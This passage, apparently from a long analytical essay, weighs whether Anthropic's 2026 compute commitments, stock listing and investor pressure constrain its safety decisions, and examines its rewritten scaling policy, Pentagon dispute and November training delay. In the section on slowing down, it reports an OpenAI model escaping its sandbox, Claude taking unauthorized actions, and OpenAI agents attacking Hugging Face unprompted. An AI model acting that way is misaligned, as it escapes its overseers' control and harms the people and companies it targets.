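Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft deal for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments.

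Other contracts are more flexible. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, but from early 2027 either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Broadcom, a chip company, will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of rent for equipment. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt. The rate is 13 percent on any notes Anthropic issues while in breach of the agreement.

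Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments totaled $900.9 billion as of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company owes $70.7 billion of that in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Most pay for what they use and can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been trying to move business customers to multi-year deals with minimum spending commitments by offering them lower rates.

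### What a delay would cost

Fixed bills increase the amount Anthropic loses when caution reduces its revenue. In the third quarter, the company spent about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure. If all of that spending rose and fell with sales, losing a dollar of revenue would save 58 cents and leave Anthropic 42 cents worse off. If none of it did, Anthropic would lose the whole dollar. The actual loss is somewhere in between, and each minimum-spend commitment moves it closer to the full dollar.

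The same arrangement benefits Anthropic when sales are rising. Zinner notes that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic roughly twice its revenue in the first six months of 2025. In the same months of 2026 they cost 55 percent of revenue, because sales had grown faster than the cost of the capacity it had already reserved.

Reserving too little compute is also expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the change to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Long commitments are therefore a sensible way to buy compute, even if they reduce the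 company's freedom to slow down.

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, says in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) that the trust and the founders hold the power, but that "the real constraint" on them will be Anthropic's need for money. The prospectus gives her view some support, because in it Anthropic tells investors that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments and that it expects its growth rate to fall.

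If revenue stopped growing and stayed at the third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year, Anthropic would fall about $26 billion short in the first year. It would have $70.7 billion of commitments to meet that year, plus cash costs other than compute, which were running at about $23 billion a year. The prospectus puts commitments through the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, which works out at about $117 billion a year from October 2027. The yearly shortfall would then be around $72 billion.

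Against this, Anthropic had its $132 billion in September and raised about $107 billion more in November, which together would last roughly four years. It has also agreed to buy capacity on Google's own chips for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves this purchase out of its table of commitments. If it is included, the money would last about three years.

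The calculation is crude, and its most doubtful assumption is that revenue stays flat. If Anthropic stopped releasing better models while its competitors continued, it would lose the customers who can leave at any time. Still, the calculation suggests that a delay of a few months would not put the payments at risk, though falling behind for a year or two could.

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that a company with too little capacity loses customers to competitors, while one with too much may be unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic therefore plans around growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to beat about nine times in ten. That would leave more room for a pause than Lipton's reading implies. But the plan still assumes growth, and it may not allow for a long voluntary pause.

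### The listing and the share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in the public offering and another $26 billion in a private sale whose buyers included Google. At the end of the first day, its market value was about $1.76 trillion.

The listing made Anthropic's staff rich. Each of the seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and NPR estimates the combined holdings of the 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million per person, although early employees presumably own most of the total. Staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day.

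Through these holdings, the share price can influence safety decisions without anyone voting. If postponing a model cut the price by 10 percent, employees would lose about $23 billion on paper. Tallarita expects that decisions to sacrifice profit for safety will move the price, giving investors a reason to press the company. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that so many new multimillionaires would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

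OpenAI's staff helped reverse a board decision without a formal vote. The board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and took him back four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Although an independent review found that the firing stemmed from a breakdown in trust and not from worries about AI safety, the episode is relevant to Anthropic's trustees. They would face employees with a great deal of money at stake. If most of the staff refused to work for a successor, the trustees' chosen directors could remove a chief executive formally but not in practice.

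Employees could also push the other way. Many joined because they worry about AI, and most people with $44 million could afford to quit a job they object to. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown, citing three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. Their accounts cover several years of growth, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the listing.

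Anthropic's directors have some legal protection if they resist pressure from investors, because directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh interests other than those of shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, compares Anthropic with Twitter, whose directors accepted a very high offer from Elon Musk in 2022. He thinks their duty to shareholders would have required them to sell even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. But experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). Directors could use that leeway to defend a release as well as a costly delay.

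Kreps thinks the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. She asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will loosen their safeguards as they face more competition, including from open Chinese models that will answer almost anything. Private companies face that pressure too, but a public company's investors can see the lost sales every quarter.

Amodei rejected the idea on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". He also argued that the listing strengthened Anthropic's resolve by improving its finances. A company spokesperson restated the aim of a race to the top and told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision.

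Amodei is right about the new cash, which would let Anthropic go longer without growing and makes Google's and Amazon's conditions easier to ignore. But the investors who provided it paid $83 a share and expect a return, and Anthropic's existing commitments already require growth.

The prospectus may be an early sign of how investors will influence the company. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Lawyers write such documents cautiously, so the tone does not prove a change of policy. But investors bought the shares without a clear warning of how much Anthropic might give up for safety, so a large sacrifice would surprise them more.

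So far the share price has moved too much for anyone to infer from it what investors think of caution. Nolan reported on November 28 that the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. By December 4, a few days after Amodei announced a delay in training the next model, the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune. Investors evidently did not treat that delay as a disaster, but it was short, and other news could easily have outweighed it.

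## 2026: decisions in which safety and revenue pulled apart

Anthropic's harshest critics think investors and rivals have already changed it. They argue that competition makes the company act as a lab with no safety mission would in its position. If they are right, Anthropic has added a competitor to the race without setting an example for the others.

Two long essays on forums where AI safety researchers write make this case. One, on governance, says Anthropic should be treated like any other frontier lab. It accuses the company's leaders of quietly weakening their safety commitments and lobbying against strong AI bills in California and New York, and it alleges that Amazon's interests influenced the California lobbying. The other argues that Anthropic's early researchers sped up the field by scaling up OpenAI's GPT models before the company existed, then did so again by founding a rival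 that competed on capabilities. The changes to Anthropic's policies are public record, but the claims about motives rest partly on unnamed sources.

The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned after three years as a researcher at Anthropic. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that his social media posts reached 100 million people. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon was criticizing AI labs in general. His criticism counts against the idea that Anthropic has made itself safe, but it does not show that Anthropic is no more careful than other labs.

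Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true simply because Anthropic is ahead, since a careful lab at the frontier may be more dangerous than a careless one two years behind.

On November 18, the day before the stock market listing, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using its safety reputation to court investors and employees while racing to build AI that improves itself. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories. They include Nate Soares, whose institute has long warned about AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting faster AI development. The two probably disagree about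 what Anthropic should do instead.

### What would count as evidence

Decisions in which safety costs Anthropic money are the useful tests of the critics' claim, because much of its other work, such as training, testing and selling models, would be the same at a purely commercial lab. The claim is stronger if Anthropic drops a safety rule because its rivals have not adopted it, or takes a precaution only after a rival has. It is weaker if Anthropic accepts a cost that rivals in the same position refuse, or if a rival adopts a safety practice it would otherwise have skipped.

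The relevant cost is the one Anthropic could expect when it made the decision. A race to the top is supposed to make caution profitable, so a sacrifice may later bring in customers, but it was still a sacrifice if nobody could count on them at the time.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

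### The rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original had required the company to pause training more powerful models if the models' abilities outran its safeguards. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the institute, which is critical of the industry, said that under the old pledge, if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

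The new version still provides for delay, but Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that the promise lapses once the company stops believing that it has "a significant lead". Under this rule, Anthropic could withhold a model as too dangerous while it is six months ahead, then sell the same model once OpenAI catches up. In the 2013 race model, too, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

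Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes the interview and adds that the policy commits Anthropic to disclose more about the risks of its models and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. The promise to match competitors is weaker than it sounds, because it lets Anthropic reduce its own safety efforts if they reduce theirs.

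The rewrite protected Anthropic against a future in which its own rule kept its best model off the market while OpenAI and Google sold theirs. It brought in no immediate revenue, and no finished model appears to have depended on it for release. The protection became more valuable within weeks, when Anthropic began signing the deals that tied part of Google's investment to Anthropic's revenue. There is no public sign that any investor asked for the change.

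Governments find it easier to require a precaution of every company if several have already adopted it, or merely agree that it matters. A defender can therefore say that voluntary policies need not be ironclad to be useful. This is a good argument for publishing safety standards, but it does not explain why others should take a standard seriously when the company that wrote it drops it under competition. Rivals can also copy an exception. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic adopted a similar clause, OpenAI gave itself room to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

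This case supports the critics, because Anthropic gave up its firmest commitment for the reason they had predicted, and did so before the commitment had required much sacrifice.

### The Pentagon dispute

In the same weeks, Anthropic was arguing with the US Department of Defense over how the department could use Claude. The department already used Claude on classified networks and had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree.

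Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He said that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. The designation threatened far more than the contract, because companies that work for the military might also have had to stop using Claude.

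Anthropic sued in March. Its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, though a company seeking an injunction has an incentive to give a high estimate. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the government had made under a separate law.

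The refusal also brought Anthropic new customers. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days, and the company's revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second. Most of that growth had other causes, but any revenue Anthropic lost by refusing is too small to see in the totals.

When Amodei refused the department's wording on February 26, he could foresee the government's anger much more easily than the downloads, so they do not make his refusal a marketing exercise. A purely commercial lab would probably have accepted the wording, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within a day of the refusal. OpenAI said its contract protected the same two principles, but it accepted the "lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had rejected. After users and employees objected, it added more explicit language on domestic surveillance.

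Here a rival strengthened its terms under pressure that Anthropic's refusal had helped create, which is close to what Amodei means by a race to the top. But the case has limits as evidence. Anthropic did not object to military work in general, and Amodei left open supporting fully autonomous weapons once they were reliable. Its ban on surveillance covered only Americans. The concession it refused to make would not have helped it train a better model, so the dispute reveals little about whether Anthropic would give up its place at the frontier.

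### A call to slow down, and a prospectus

That became a practical question in the summer, when AI agents began to break out of their developers' limits. OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. After incidents of its own, Anthropic suspended work in some training environments, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had product teams stop developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This slowed Anthropic's business, but OpenAI was accepting a similar slowdown at the same time.

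In September, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

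Amodei's remedy was "pacing", which meant giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they had done so, without halting progress. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access who check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Limits on the speed of progress would have to wait for agreement among companies in democratic countries, and later with authoritarian governments. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei also wanted an antitrust waiver so that American labs could coordinate.

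So the step Anthropic took alone was the one that cost it little revenue. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a company that paces itself alone has no such guarantee.

The prospectus followed in October. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will not pace the frontier by itself, because anything beyond that has to apply across the industry. The prospectus and the essay agree on this point. Anthropic had already argued that if one lab paused alone, "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes that passage second-hand.

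The two documents are harder to reconcile on recursive self-improvement. In the essay, Amodei wrote that the industry must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". By Mowshowitz's account, the prospectus makes it the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Nolan notes that the prospectus also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But if Mowshowitz is right, they bought shares in a company whose future depends on a process that its chief executive wants the law to slow down.

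Amodei can answer, as he did in the Gulf memo, that it is consistent to want a rule for everyone while declining to follow it alone. That answers people who want Anthropic to stop altogether. It is a weaker reason for refusing any delay, because a company three months ahead can spend two of those months on safety and still be ahead.

### The November delay

On November 30, Amodei announced a delay of this limited kind. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the learned settings that a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by January was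 not good enough, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If the pause lasts, it could cost the company more revenue than the training delay, although it can still sell the models it has already released.

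The third measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) explains his argument that even a two-week wait prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends.

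Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when trading opened that day, though rumours had also circulated over the weekend that the company had found a way to defeat encryption.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its quantitative model of AI progress to estimate how long the measures would delay particular capabilities. Lifland (2026) describes the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The outcomes vary widely, and the group reports the median.

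| Measure | Estimated median postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, if kept up throughout AI's rapid takeoff | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait required by law | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

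On these figures, the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous AI by only 5 to 7 percent of that time, probably mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, but Anthropic has promised only to try it. The estimate for the legal waiting period rests on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

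Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they measure different things. A six-week delay may use up much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while giving the world a few extra days. But if Anthropic uses those weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the next model will be safer even if it arrives hardly any later.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend its compute on the later stages anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower. A third pointed to the transfer of researchers to safety work as a separate sacrifice. It is a considerable one, since Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior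 leaders, from the teams that build its models. The embedded evaluators, who have started work, should be able to see whether those people return to their old jobs.

Mowshowitz's objection would hold even if the delay were entirely genuine. Amodei concedes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also accelerates AI. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which is not worthwhile if the "top" is still far from safe. He adds that Amodei accepts a company can set an example from second place.

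Even so, this decision is better evidence in Anthropic's favor than the September essay. Anthropic slowed part of its work without waiting for an agreement, even though, by Mowshowitz's reading, it had just told investors that pacing needed the whole industry. The decision was also compatible with the rewritten scaling policy, which allows for delay while Anthropic is ahead.

### Whether rivals followed

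The clearest match is on embedded evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called them "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. OpenAI had its own reasons to invite evaluators after its agents had attacked another company, so Anthropic may have influenced how OpenAI responded more than whether it did. The White House later recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

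OpenAI has not matched the November measures. Its essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but no waiting period. OpenAI had slowed down first, however, when an accident prompted it to pause training in August. According to InfoQ, Amodei's essay credits OpenAI with having assessed the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore each partly responding to the other's safety practices.

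Google DeepMind had announced no comparable delay by early December. 凤凰网科技's *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026) cites a Financial Times report in which DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed Gemini's recent gains and faster releases partly to recursive self-improvement.

Amodei thinks imitation works mainly through recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He says customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. He names no practice that spread this way, but the mechanism is plausible, since labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about AI. Safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic therefore have some power over the company, because the method stops working if the candidates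 Anthropic most wants no longer believe it is the careful choice.
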